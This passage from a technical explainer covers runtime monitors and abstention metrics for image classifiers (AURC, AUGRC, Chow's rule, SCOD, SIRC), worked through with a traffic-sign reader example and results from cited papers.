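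| Frosted blur, large | 40.7 | 28.4 / 43.3 | 8.3 / 10.4 | 30.6 / 46.0 |
| Gaussian noise, small | 31.9 | 31.9 / 67.9 | 3.9 / 11.4 | 31.9 / 67.9 |
| Gaussian noise, medium | 60.0 | 60.0 / 40.0 | 3.7 / 14.6 | 60.0 / 40.0 |
| Gaussian noise, large | 81.6 | 81.6 / 18.4 | 4.7 / 8.5 | 81.6 / 18.4 |

The OOD monitor's alarms did not track the model's error rate. Medium fog raised the error rate only from 20% to 26%, but the monitor flagged 79% of those pictures. Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the error rate, to 39%, but the monitor flagged 19% of those pictures, about the same share as for undistorted ones. Frosted blur of that strength apparently changes the four simple properties too little to trigger an alarm.

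Whether the alarms in fog were mistakes depends on what the monitors are meant to detect. By the system's specification, which calls for clear daylight without fog, every foggy picture should raise an alarm, even though the model found the runway correctly in 71% of those with the heaviest fog. The ODD monitor could not check the weather because the dataset has no weather records. Dario and colleagues accept many alarms on distorted pictures because they expect such pictures to be rare, but they still conclude that the monitors withhold too many correct answers to be used in safety-critical systems.

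The OMS monitor failed under noise. With the heaviest noise, it stopped only 6% of the wrong answers but withheld 46% of the right ones, which is far worse than random alarms. This is probably because it examines the logits of each runway the model has marked, so it has nothing to examine when the model misses the runway. Dario and colleagues recommend using the OOD monitor first to filter out clearly distorted pictures, then using the OMS monitor on the rest. The noise results support that order, since the OOD monitor flagged nearly all the noisy pictures and doesn't depend on the model, which the noise had disabled.

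## How do selective classification metrics score a classifier that may abstain?

A gate meant to stop errors is useful even if no unknown sign ever appears, because the sign reader misreads one German sign in ten. Selective classification is the branch of machine learning that studies classifiers that may abstain, or withhold an answer that is likely to be wrong. Most of its tests use only ID inputs, so for detector A only the 9,000 German signs matter here. Papers in this field usually use a confidence score, the reverse of a novelty score, and the classifier abstains when the score is too low.

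### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe a classifier that abstains at a fixed threshold:

coverage = answers passed on / all inputs

selective risk = wrong answers passed on / answers passed on

Detector A withholds 450 answers on German signs and passes on 8,550, of which 720 are wrong. Its coverage is 95% and its selective risk is 8.4%. Without the detector, the coverage would be 100% and the risk 10%.

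Judging that improvement requires knowing what 450 alarms could have achieved. Random alarms would have left the risk at 10%. A perfect detector would have raised all 450 on misread signs, leaving 450 errors among 8,550 answers, a risk of 5.3%. Detector A therefore achieved a third of the possible reduction.

Either number is easy to improve at the expense of the other, so researchers often fix one and report the other. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports selective risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, also reports the coverage at a chosen risk. If a carmaker wanted at most 5% of the displayed signs to be wrong, a perfect detector could achieve that at 94.7% coverage.

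### Chow's rule

How often a classifier should abstain depends on what errors and abstentions cost. C. K. Chow worked out the answer in papers on character recognition in 1957 and 1970. Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, an error costs C and an abstention costs c. If the answer has a probability p of being right, giving it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Chow's rule is to abstain when this exceeds the cost of abstaining:

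(1 − p)C > c, or equivalently 1 − p > c/C.

If a wrong sign on the dashboard is ten times as bad as a blank display, the system should withhold every answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the two are equally bad, the system should never abstain.

We can use the same penalties to decide whether detector A is worth having. If the penalty is 10 for an error and 1 for a blank display, the classifier's 900 errors without the detector add up to 9,000. With the detector, 720 errors and 450 blank displays add up to 7,650. But if the penalty for an error is only 2, the total is 1,800 without the detector and 1,890 with it, so the driver is better off without it. The break-even penalty for an error is 2.5, because two in five of the detector's alarms on German signs stop an error.

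Chow's rule needs the true probability that an answer is right, and softmax often overstates it. If the network reports 95% for answers that are right only 80% of the time, the system estimates their expected loss at 0.5 instead of 2 and shows them to the driver. Calibration adjusts the reported probabilities to match how often the answers are right.

### The risk–coverage curve and AURC

A carmaker that knows how it weighs errors against abstentions needs only one threshold, but researchers who don't know how a method will be used want to score it across all possible uses, so they draw a risk–coverage curve. They sort the N test inputs by confidence and accept only the most confident answer, then the two most confident, and so on up to all N. For each k, they plot the coverage k/N against the selective risk R_k, the share of errors among the k most confident answers. A good confidence score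 keeps the curve low until coverage is nearly complete.

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv introduced in 2018, is the average of these risks:

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N.

A lower AURC is better. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the expected risk is the same at every coverage, so AURC is about equal to the classifier's error rate, or 0.10 for the sign reader. A perfect ranking, with every right answer ahead of every wrong one, has an AURC of e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e) on a large test set, where e is the error rate. This is 0.0052 for the sign reader.

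A classifier with more errors has a higher AURC even under a perfect ranking. Geifman and colleagues therefore also proposed the excess AURC (E-AURC), the difference between the measured AURC and the AURC of a perfect ranking. E-AURC still depends on accuracy, although people often take it as a measure of the ranking alone. A random ranking has an E-AURC of 0.095 if the classifier gets 10% of inputs wrong and 0.25 if it gets 30% wrong. *When should we trust the annotation?* divides the E-AURC by its value for a random ranking, so that 0 means perfect and 1 means random at any error rate.

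### How much one confident error weighs

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) objects to how AURC weighs errors. An error at rank 1 is part of every R_k, and for small k it is a large share of the answers passed on. With ten predictions and one error at rank 1, the risks are 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/10, which average 0.293. If the error is at rank 10 instead, only the last risk is above zero and the average is 0.010.

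Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with what they call generalized risk, the probability that an input is both accepted and wrong:

generalized risk = wrong answers passed on / all inputs.

For detector A, the generalized risk is 720/9,000, or 8.0%, which is the chance that the next German sign will lead to a wrong display. The selective risk of 8.4% is the chance that a displayed answer is wrong. Averaging the generalized risk over all coverages gives the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC). The error at rank 1 now adds 1/10 at each of the ten steps, which averages to 0.100, and the error at rank 10 still adds 0.010.

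| Rank of the error (1 = most confident) | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 0.085 | 0.060 |
| 8 | 0.034 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Moving an error down one rank always improves AUGRC by the same amount, 0.010. AURC improves by 0.100 when the error moves from rank 1 to rank 2, nine times as much as when it moves from rank 9 to rank 10. This imbalance grows with the size of the test set. Among 9,000 signs, an error at the very top adds about 14 times as much to AURC as one in the middle, but only twice as much to AUGRC.

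As a result, a system can have a better AURC than another and be worse in every other respect. The table below compares three ways of ranking ten predictions. AUROC here measures error detection and is the probability that a wrong answer has lower confidence than a right one.

| Ranks of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC for errors | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.110 |
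| 5 and 6 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.110 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.180 |

The system in the last row has lower accuracy and a worse AUROC than the system in the first row, but a better AURC, because it makes no errors among its most confident predictions. The system in the first row has the better AUGRC.

AUGRC depends only on these two quantities. With a as the accuracy and A as the AUROC for errors,

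AUGRC = (1 − A) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

The formula holds for large test sets. For ten predictions with one error, it gives 0.095 and 0.005 instead of 0.100 and 0.010, because it integrates over coverage instead of adding up ten steps. AUGRC is half the probability that, of two randomly drawn inputs, either both are misclassified or only one is and it has the higher confidence, so AUGRC cannot exceed 0.5. Traub and colleagues describe it as the full probability.

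If the sign reader's confidence had an AUROC of 0.80 for detecting errors, its AUGRC would be 0.023, meaning that 2.3% of German signs would lead to a wrong display, averaged over all coverages. Random confidence scores would give an AUGRC of 0.050, and perfect ones would give 0.005.

### Why a score should not ignore accuracy

Reporting only the AUROC for errors would avoid the weighting problem, but it can reward a classifier for making more errors. Suppose developers retrain the sign reader, and it repeats its old 900 errors and also misreads 900 signs that it used to get right. It gives the new errors lower confidence than every right answer. If the AUROC for the old errors stays at 0.80, the new errors have an AUROC of 1 and the average rises to 0.90. By this measure the retrained system is much better, although it makes twice as many errors. Its AUGRC worsens, rising from 0.023 to 0.036.

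This can happen with real methods, because some of them change how the classifier is trained and therefore which inputs it gets wrong. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that each such method creates its own test set. They trace the problem to the separate histories of four research fields, all of which say they want to catch a classifier's failures:

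- Misclassification detection uses the AUROC for errors, which ignores how many errors there are.
- OOD detection tests whether the score finds inputs from another dataset, whether or not the classifier gets them wrong.
- Uncertainty quantification often uses measures such as the log-likelihood, which only work for probabilities. They also combine the quality of the ranking with the accuracy of the probabilities.
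- Selective classification measures risk and coverage, but almost always on familiar data.

These protocols make many comparisons impossible. For example, log-likelihood can't score a Mahalanobis distance, because the distance is not a probability. ConfidNet, DeepGamblers and a method by DeVries and Taylor are technically similar, but nobody had compared all three because they came from different fields.

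Jaeger and colleagues tested methods from all four fields together on six image datasets, with added shifts ranging from blur to new classes. Their primary measure was AURC, which they recommended because it covers both accuracy and ranking. The table gives some of the results for small convolutional networks on familiar data. The values are AURC × 1,000, and lower is better.

| Score | iWildCam (wild animals) | BREEDS (photographs) | Camelyon (tissue slides) | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
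|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 62.3 | 8.19 | 10.1 | 70.2 | 5.62 | 4.85 |
| Averaged softmax | 52.6 | 7.79 | 6.93 | 67.0 | 5.23 | 4.75 |
| Averaged softmax, DeepGamblers training | 54.8 | 7.05 | 4.30 | 66.3 | 5.29 | 4.63 |
| DeepGamblers' own score | 101 | 11.0 | 4.08 | 89.8 | 5.39 | 5.68 |
| ConfidNet | 143 | 8.30 | 5.04 | 72.7 | 5.32 | 4.81 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 95.8 | 9.71 | 33.8 | 91.3 | 5.22 | 7.27 |

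ConfidNet trains an extra part of the network to predict the probability the classifier gives to the true class. DeepGamblers trains the classifier with an extra output for abstaining. "Averaged softmax" runs each picture through the network 50 times, with random parts switched off, and averages the probabilities.

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beat the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. This is true of the three specialised scores, each of which did much worse than MSP on at least one dataset. But they also count averaged softmax as a baseline, and averaging lowered the AURC of plain MSP on all six datasets. Averaging takes 50 runs per image, which is a lot of computation for a dashboard computer.

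OOD scores did poorly on familiar data. With a vision transformer as the classifier, the Mahalanobis score had a higher (worse) AURC than MSP on all six datasets, although it had detected novel images better than the energy score did in the tests by Urrea-Castaño and colleagues.

Including the classifier's accuracy in the score can change which method ranks higher. ConfidNet had a higher AUROC for detecting errors than averaged softmax on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as originally reported. But averaged softmax used a classifier that dropout training had made more accurate, and it had the better AURC on both datasets. AUGRC later gave the same order, so the result does not depend on the faults of AURC.

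Rounding had also made the softmax baseline score worse. A confident network can produce probabilities so close to 1 that the computer rounds them to exactly 1, so those inputs can no longer be ranked against each other. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and the usual 32-bit numbers, this happened for 82% of the images. Switching to 64-bit numbers lowered the AURC of MSP from 0.0035 to 0.0010 with the same classifier.

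### How the rankings changed

Three of the four people who recommended AURC in 2022 later coauthored the paper that proposes replacing it with AUGRC. In that paper, Traub and colleagues reused the 2022 benchmark and ranked 13 scores on each dataset by both AURC and AUGRC. To check that the ranks were stable, they drew 500 resamples of each test set and averaged the ranks. The top three scores differed between the two metrics on five of the six datasets.

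The ranks seem to change less on the original test sets. The same three scores ranked highest under both measures on iWildCam, Camelyon and CIFAR-100, and no ranks changed on Camelyon. On BREEDS, however, one score rose from seventh to second. The choice of measure will mostly not affect whether a method is judged good or bad, but it may affect which method is judged best.

Traub and colleagues examined a CIFAR-10 example in which DeepGamblers' own score had higher accuracy and a better ranking than the entropy of an averaged softmax, but a worse AURC. Among all 13 scores, DeepGamblers' was eighth by AURC and third by AUGRC, while the entropy was fifth and seventh. Four of DeepGamblers' 446 errors produced the first four peaks in its risk–coverage curve, up to a coverage of about 27%. The images with the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabelled. AURC can therefore amplify mistakes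 in the labels. If a clear "speed limit 50" sign were labelled 60 in the test data, a confident correct answer would count as the worst possible error.

### A defence of AURC

AURC was still widely used in 2026, often without any argument for it. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) give one in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*. They study programs that classify Android apps as harmless or malicious and refer doubtful cases to human analysts. Errors made with high confidence never reach an analyst, so they chose excess AURC over AUGRC because it penalises such errors more heavily. The two metrics ranked methods similarly in their comparison, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Because excess AURC depends on the error rate, they report it alongside the F1 of the classifier without abstention.

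In a test of 16 confidence scores over 30 months of new apps, the method with the best F1 never had the best excess AURC.

Their reason for preferring AURC is less convincing for the system they describe, which aims to refer 400 apps a month, about 12% of those that arrive. At that setting, an error at the edge of the most confident 1% of answers and an error in the middle of the ranking both get through and do the same harm. AURC gives the first error nearly seven times the weight of the second, while AUGRC gives it twice the weight. Selective risk at 88% coverage would weigh them equally. AURC's heavy weighting of the most confident errors makes more sense for a system that acts only on its most confident answers, such as one that deletes apps without human review.

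AURC and AUGRC ignore how serious an error is if they count all errors alike. If one sign reader makes a serious error with high confidence and a minor one with low confidence, and another does the reverse, their AURCs are equal. But a threshold that catches only the low-confidence errors lets the first reader's serious error through. *UtilityBench* (2026), which deals with language models, proves that AURC and excess AURC cannot detect such differences. It also shows that AURC can rank one system higher when a measure that includes severity ranks the other higher. Both AURC and AUGRC can weight each error by its severity instead of counting it as 1, but then someone has to set the weights, as for Chow's rule.

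### Calculating AURC from a finite test

Papers also calculate AURC in different ways. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points of the curve with straight lines and divides the area by the width of the coverage range, which starts at 1/n instead of zero. It also warns that combining the predictions of five separately calibrated models gives a different AURC from averaging their five AURCs. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tries to reproduce an earlier result about language models, but the original did not state the coverage range it used. The paper therefore calculates the area both over the whole curve and up to a coverage of 73.7%. The main comparison has the same result over both ranges, but the margin is smaller over the shorter one.

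Ties in confidence also need a rule, particularly when rounding gives thousands of inputs a confidence of 1. *ShiftGuard* averages the risk over all possible orders of the tied inputs, so the result doesn't depend on how the file is sorted.

The curve is least reliable at its left end. At a coverage of 0.1%, the risk for the German signs is computed from nine answers, so one error changes it by 11 percentage points. *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) notes that the curve may not be complete as coverage approaches zero.

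Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) studied how well a sample estimates the AURC one would get with unlimited data. In *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, they write it as an average of errors in which each error has the weight

α = −ln(1 − G),

where G is the share of inputs with lower or equal confidence. The weight is 0.69 in the middle of the ranking, 2.3 at the top tenth and 4.6 at the top hundredth, and it grows without limit towards the top. Over all inputs the weights average 1, so AURC redistributes the error rate among the ranks. In a sample of n inputs, the usual calculation replaces the weight at the top with 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is 2.9 for ten inputs and 7.5 for a thousand.

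Zhou and colleagues prove that the usual estimate is generally biased but approaches the true value as the sample grows, with an error of order √(ln n / n). Halving the error therefore takes slightly more than four times as much data. Their abstract states a faster rate, which the proof does not support. In tests with batches of 8 to 1,024 images or product reviews, the usual estimate improved steadily with batch size. SELE, a simplified version that other researchers had proposed as a lower bound, remained too low.

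Because the weights make AURC a weighted average, developers can also train a network to reduce it. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 this way and got an AURC of 0.0447 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.0497 after ordinary training. Fine-tuning with SELE gave the same 0.0447, so a poor estimate of AURC can still be a good training target. The experiment does not show whether AUGRC also improved.

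### What limits a selective classifier

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) study why real systems fall short of a perfect ranking. At each coverage, they subtract the accuracy of the answers passed on from the accuracy that a perfect ranking would give. For detector A at 95% coverage, this gap is 94.7% − 91.6%, or about 3.2 percentage points. The average gap over all coverages equals the excess AURC.

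They attribute the gap to five sources:

- Some inputs are ambiguous, like the worn sign that could equally well read 30 or 80.
- The classifier may be too simple for the task.
- The confidence score may rank wrong answers above right ones.
- The test set may be too small to measure the gap precisely.
- Training may have gone imperfectly, or the inputs may have changed since.

Their formula bounds the gap by the sum of these terms, but it is wrong as printed. Its term for the shortcoming of a two-class classifier compares the probability that the classifier's answer is right with the probability that the true class is 1. Suppose the true class is 1 for a random 10% of inputs and the classifier always answers 1. The two probabilities are equal, so this term is zero and the bound is 10%, but the gap at a coverage of 5% is 90%. The bound would hold if the term instead measured how far the classifier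 falls short of the best possible accuracy. But the terms for ambiguity and for the classifier would then add up to the whole selective risk, which the gap already can never exceed. The list is therefore useful for diagnosis, but it does not divide the gap into separate shares.

Like AUROC, AURC and AUGRC depend on the order of the scores but not on their size, so they stay the same if developers calibrate every score with the same increasing function. Only Chow's rule benefits from such calibration, because it compares a probability with a cost.

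Temperature scaling, the most common calibration method, is a partial exception. It divides all logits by one number before softmax, which can change how inputs rank by top probability if there are more than two classes. Suppose a classifier gives one sign a top logit of 3, with a rival at 2 and no other plausible class, and gives a blurred sign a top logit of 3, with nine rivals at 0. Their top probabilities are 73% and 69%. Dividing the logits by 0.5 changes these to 88% and 98%, so the blurred sign now ranks higher. In tests on CIFAR-100 with three networks, temperature scaling made the probabilities more accurate but left the excess AURC almost unchanged.

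The largest reductions came from averaging five separately trained networks. Rabanser and Papernot credit this to a better ranking, but a lower excess AURC alone doesn't show this, because excess AURC also falls when a classifier makes fewer errors. Zhou and colleagues cite work suggesting that such ensembles help mainly by improving the predictions. The same caution applies to the finding that larger networks had smaller gaps. Separating the two effects requires reporting accuracy and the AUROC for detecting errors alongside the area.

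Rabanser and Papernot also distorted CIFAR-10 images at increasing strengths and tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a different hospital. The gap grew as the distortion got stronger, so a curve drawn from familiar data overstates how well abstaining will work in conditions such as fog.

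## How are novel inputs and classification errors combined in one score?

A classifier trained on German traffic signs can display a wrong speed limit because it misread a German sign or because the sign was Chinese, and either error misleads the driver just as much. Most tests of OOD detection count only the errors caused by Chinese signs, and most tests of selective classification include only German signs. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) counts both kinds of error and calls the task selective classification in the presence of OOD data (SCOD).

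### The mix of inputs and the relative cost

SCOD has two parameters. The first, α, is the share of incoming inputs that are ID, so the OOD share π is 1 − α. The other, β, sets how bad the two kinds of error are. A wrong answer on an ID input costs β, any answer on an OOD input costs 1 − β, and a right answer costs nothing. Xia and Bouganis count only novel classes as OOD. The SCOD risk is the average cost of the answers passed on:

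SCOD risk = (β × wrong ID answers passed on + (1 − β) × OOD answers passed on) / all answers passed on.

With β = 0.5, this is half the ordinary selective risk. Developers can choose β, but they usually know little about α, which depends on the roads.

When all OOD inputs belong to novel classes, the same inputs should raise an alarm under SCOD as in OMS detection. Suppose a detector gives a Chinese sign and a scratched German sign the same novelty score. A test of OOD detection counts this against the detector. Under SCOD, the tie does no harm if the classifier misreads the scratched sign, because the system should withhold both answers. But the misread sign should score higher than the German signs that the classifier reads correctly, which a test of OOD detection doesn't measure.

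Xia and Bouganis point out that a gate should withhold the answer whether the uncertainty comes from an ambiguous input or an unfamiliar one, so it may not need the distinction that many researchers try to draw between the two.

### A second detector for the sign reader

Suppose another detector, B, runs on the same 10,000 signs as detector A and with the same classifier.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
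|---|---|---|
| Alarms on OOD signs | 700 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |
| Alarms on German signs | 450 of 9,000 | 450 of 9,000 |
| Right answers withheld | 270 | 45 |
| Misread German signs passed on | 720 | 495 |
| OOD signs passed on | 300 | 500 |
| Coverage | 88.5% | 90.5% |
| Selective risk | 11.5% | 11.0% |

B is worse than A at detecting novel inputs, catching 50% of them instead of 70% at the same false-alarm rate of 5%. But 405 of B's 450 alarms on German signs stop a wrong answer, compared with 180 of A's. B therefore lets through fewer wrong answers than A (995 compared with 1,020) and withholds far fewer right ones.

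B's lead depends on the mix of signs. Detector A passes on a wrong answer for 8% of German signs and 30% of unknown ones, and B does so for 5.5% and 50%. A lets fewer errors through when

0.08(1 − π) + 0.30π < 0.055(1 − π) + 0.50π,

which means when the OOD share π exceeds one ninth. The test set, at 10%, is just below that. With 1,200 unknown signs instead of 1,000, A would let through 1,080 errors and B 1,095. (A's selective risk becomes lower only at an OOD share of about 12.5%, because B passes on more answers.)

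The relative cost has the same effect as the mix. The errors that A lets through cost less in total than B's when

π/(1 − π) × (1 − β)/β > 1/8.

If 1% of signs are unknown, A comes out ahead only if answering on an unknown sign is more than 12 times as bad as misreading a German sign. Using equal numbers of ID and OOD pictures in the test set puts A ahead unless misreading a German sign is at least eight times as bad as answering on an unknown one.

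### Which detectors gain and which lose

Xia and Bouganis trained networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them with nine OOD datasets, which ranged from similar ImageNet classes to colonoscopy frames and pure noise. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 that misclassified 19% of its ID test pictures. The threshold passes 95% of the correctly classified pictures, and each cell gives the percentage of other pictures that also pass, so lower is better.

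| Score | Misclassified ID | OOD, average | Similar ImageNet classes | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.1 | 43.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 |
| Softmax entropy | 54.1 | 38.2 | 58.5 | 51.6 |
| Energy | 69.8 | 35.3 | 68.7 | 29.1 |
| GradNorm | 87.9 | 44.4 | 86.9 | 13.1 |
| ViM | 78.1 | 38.1 | 80.3 | 0.3 |
| SIRC (MSP and residual) | 52.1 | 35.0 | 60.0 | 11.0 |
| SIRC (entropy and residual) | 54.0 | 30.1 | 58.9 | 4.9 |

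Entropy measures how evenly softmax spreads probability over the classes. The residual measures how much of an input's feature vector lies outside the directions in which the training features vary most, and ViM adds it to the energy score.

Energy and ViM let through fewer OOD pictures than MSP on average, but many more misclassified ones. Xia and Bouganis conclude that such scores improve OOD detection mainly by moving misclassified ID inputs closer to correctly classified ones, which helps a detector judged on OOD detection and hurts one judged on SCOD. This conclusion fits their example of plant and animal photographs, where energy let through 32% of the OOD pictures and MSP 33%. It doesn't explain the results on noise or medical images, where energy separated OOD pictures from correctly classified ones much better than MSP did.

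If both kinds of error are weighted equally, the averages in the table imply that energy would let through fewer wrong answers than MSP only if more than about 30% of inputs were OOD. Xia and Bouganis saw similar crossovers when they varied α and β. MSP was best when ID errors made up most of the risk, and other scores improved relative to it as OOD inputs became more common or were weighted more heavily. On the OOD datasets closest to ImageNet, however, energy and ViM never matched MSP.

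Besides the risk at this threshold, they report the area under the curve of risk against the share of correct answers passed on. Like the AUROC for errors, this area largely leaves out the classifier's accuracy, so it works only for comparing detectors on the same classifier.

### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis's own method, Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), starts from a softmax score and uses a second score mainly when that second score is extreme. Written as a novelty score with MSP as its starting point, it is

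s(x) = (1 − p)(1 + exp(−b(k − a))),

where p is the highest softmax probability and k is a score that tends to be lower for OOD inputs, such as the negative of the residual. They set a three standard deviations below the ID mean of k, and b to one divided by the standard deviation.

Suppose the classifier classifies a sign with p = 0.9. If k is at its ID mean, the second factor is 1.05 and s is 0.105, so the features hardly change the score. If k is five standard deviations below the mean, the factor is 8.4 and s is 0.84. A sign with ordinary features would get that score only if its softmax probability were as low as 0.2.

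In the table, combining MSP with the residual cut the share of OOD pictures let through from 43% to 35%, without changing the share of misclassified ID pictures let through. SIRC also did little damage when the second score was useless. On the colonoscopy frames, where the residual alone was worse than guessing, adding it to entropy through SIRC raised the share of frames let through by less than one percentage point. ViM let through 30 points more than energy alone.

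But because SIRC multiplies, s is 0 whenever rounding makes p exactly 1, however strange the features are. A Chinese sign could therefore be accepted.

### The optimal rule

The best possible rule follows from the costs. Let r(x) be the probability that the classifier is wrong about x if x is an ID input, and let g(x) = p_out(x)/p_in(x) be the ratio of the OOD density to the ID density at x. This is the inverse of the density ratio used earlier for novelty detection, so a high g(x) suggests an unknown sign. Suppose a wrong answer on an ID input costs 1, an answer on an OOD input costs K, and a withheld answer costs c. Up to a common factor, the expected costs for x are

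- passing the answer on: (1 − π) p_in(x) r(x) + π p_out(x) K
- withholding it: ((1 − π) p_in(x) + π p_out(x)) c

The system should withhold the answer when passing it on would cost more. Dividing both sides by (1 − π) p_in(x) gives the rule: withhold when

r(x) + (K − c) · π/(1 − π) · g(x) > c.

In *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) prove a slightly more general version, in which the penalty for withholding an answer can differ between ID and OOD inputs. In *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024) derive the same form from a limit on how many answers the system may withhold.

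If no inputs are OOD, the second term disappears and Chow's rule remains. If only OOD inputs matter, the decision should depend on g(x) alone. If answering on an OOD input is as bad as any other wrong answer (K = 1), the rule is again Chow's, applied to the total probability of a wrong answer from any cause.

Suppose K = 1 and c = 0.1, so showing a wrong sign is ten times as bad as leaving the display blank. A crisp picture has r = 0.02 and is twice as typical of unknown signs as of German ones, so g = 2. If 10% of signs are unknown, the left side is 0.02 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.22, and the display should stay blank. If 1% are unknown, the left side is about 0.04, and the display should show the answer. A worn German sign that could equally be a 30 or an 80 has r = 0.5, so the display should stay blank at either rate of unknown signs, even if g is zero.

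A high softmax probability can't replace the second term. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the same work, describes how softmax can mislead when one class is missing from training. Softmax gives that class no probability, however likely it is. Suppose one picture has a 0.90 probability of showing an unknown sign, 0.09 of showing a "30" and 0.01 of showing an "80". An ideal classifier for German signs would give "30" a probability of 0.9. Another picture certainly shows a German sign, with probability 0.6 of being a "30" and 0.4 of being an "80". MSP ranks the first picture above the second, although "30" has a 9% chance of being right on the first and a 60% chance on the second.

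The preprint describes the optimal decision as the exact opposite of MSP, because that decision withholds an answer when the softmax probability is above a threshold. That description exaggerates the conflict. The threshold differs for each picture, so high confidence alone is not a reason to withhold an answer.

### Three ways to state a requirement

A carmaker may find it hard to put a blank display and an answer on a Chinese sign on the same scale. Franc and colleagues therefore offer two alternatives to the cost-based model:

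- The bounded TPR–FPR model sets a minimum share of ID inputs to pass and a maximum share of OOD inputs that may pass with them. Among the detectors that satisfy both limits, the best has the lowest error rate on the ID answers it passes on.
- The bounded precision–recall model keeps the minimum share of ID inputs to pass, but replaces the other limit with a minimum for precision, here the share of passed inputs that are ID.

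All three models lead to a rule of the form r(x) + μg(x) > λ, with different values of the weight μ and the threshold λ.

Detectors A and B both pass 95% of German signs, and the classifier's error rate on those signs is 8.4% with A and 5.8% with B. If the carmaker lets at most 40% of unknown signs through, only A qualifies, but at a limit of 50% both qualify and B is better because its error rate is lower. Under the precision–recall model, the choice also depends on how common unknown signs are on the road. In the original test, 96.6% of the inputs that A passes are German signs, compared with 94.5% for B, so only A meets a minimum of 95%. If only 1% of signs were unknown, both would exceed 99% and B would be the better choice.

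Because the optimal rule needs two quantities, Franc and colleagues propose detectors that output two scores, one for errors and one for novelty, whose relative weight is chosen afterwards. They illustrate this with simulated data, for which r and g can be calculated exactly. The novelty score alone had the best AUROC but a worse selective risk than a combination, and the error score alone couldn't meet the limits. However, their description of the data doesn't match these results. They place the OOD inputs around the centre of one familiar class, where the classifier is more accurate than average. Withholding answers there should raise the error rate on the remaining ID inputs above its starting value of about 20%, but they report 15.7%. The support for using two scores therefore comes from the proof rather than the simulation.

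They also combined MSP with KNN, a score based on the distance to the nearest training examples in feature space. The classifier recognised CIFAR-10 pictures, and the OOD inputs came from CIFAR-100. When 80% of ID pictures and at most 21% of OOD pictures were accepted, the selective risk was 0.676% for MSP, 0.665% for KNN and 0.652% for the combination. The combination therefore made one fewer error than KNN in about 7,700 accepted pictures. To compute their metric, they also choose the weight and threshold on the same examples they report results for, so a combination can't do worse than either of its parts.

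Franc and colleagues' combinations did not always beat the other methods, although they write that the combinations did so consistently in all metrics. In all three CIFAR-10 tests, MSP combined with ViM only tied with MSP alone on selective risk. With handwritten digits as ID data and pictures of clothes as OOD data, the existing method ReAct had an AUROC of 0.985, compared with 0.976 for the better combination.

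### Putting estimates into the rule

Nobody knows r(x) and g(x) for real pictures, so Narasimhan and colleagues use estimates instead, an approach called a plug-in estimator. The simplest version uses 1 − MSP for r(x) and an existing novelty score for the density ratio. The developers then tune one number until the system withholds the share of answers they allow.

In their main experiments, half of the test inputs were OOD, and an answer on an OOD input carried three times the penalty of a misclassified ID input. Novel inputs therefore count for much more in the score than they would on a road where unknown signs are rare. The results below are for an ImageNet classifier trained without OOD images. Each value is the area under a curve of this weighted risk against the share of answers withheld, and lower is better. "L1" uses the sum of the absolute feature values as the novelty score.

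| OOD data | MSP | SIRC, L1 | SIRC, residual | Plug-in, L1 | Plug-in, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.227 | 0.222 | 0.211 | 0.261 | 0.191 |
| LSUN | 0.234 | 0.229 | 0.198 | 0.257 | 0.170 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.241 | 0.248 | 0.178 | 0.337 | 0.145 |
| Colorectal tissue | 0.218 | 0.220 | 0.161 | 0.283 | 0.149 |
| iNaturalist | 0.195 | 0.196 | 0.175 | 0.219 | 0.162 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.226 | 0.219 | 0.270 | 0.252 |
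| OpenImages-O | 0.203 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.222 | 0.215 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.313 | 0.327 | 0.333 | 0.378 |

With the residual, the plug-in estimator was the best method on five datasets and worse than plain MSP on the other three. With L1, it was worse than MSP on all eight, while SIRC stayed close to MSP. Narasimhan and colleagues attribute these failures to the novelty scores, which detect OOD images poorly on some of the datasets. This fits their theory, which guarantees a good result only if the estimates of r(x) and the density ratio are good. The L1 score wasn't designed to estimate a density ratio, and a weighted sum can let a bad novelty score override a good softmax score. SIRC is safer, though not optimal, when nobody has tested the novelty score on the kind of OOD inputs the system will meet.

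### What ID data cannot teach

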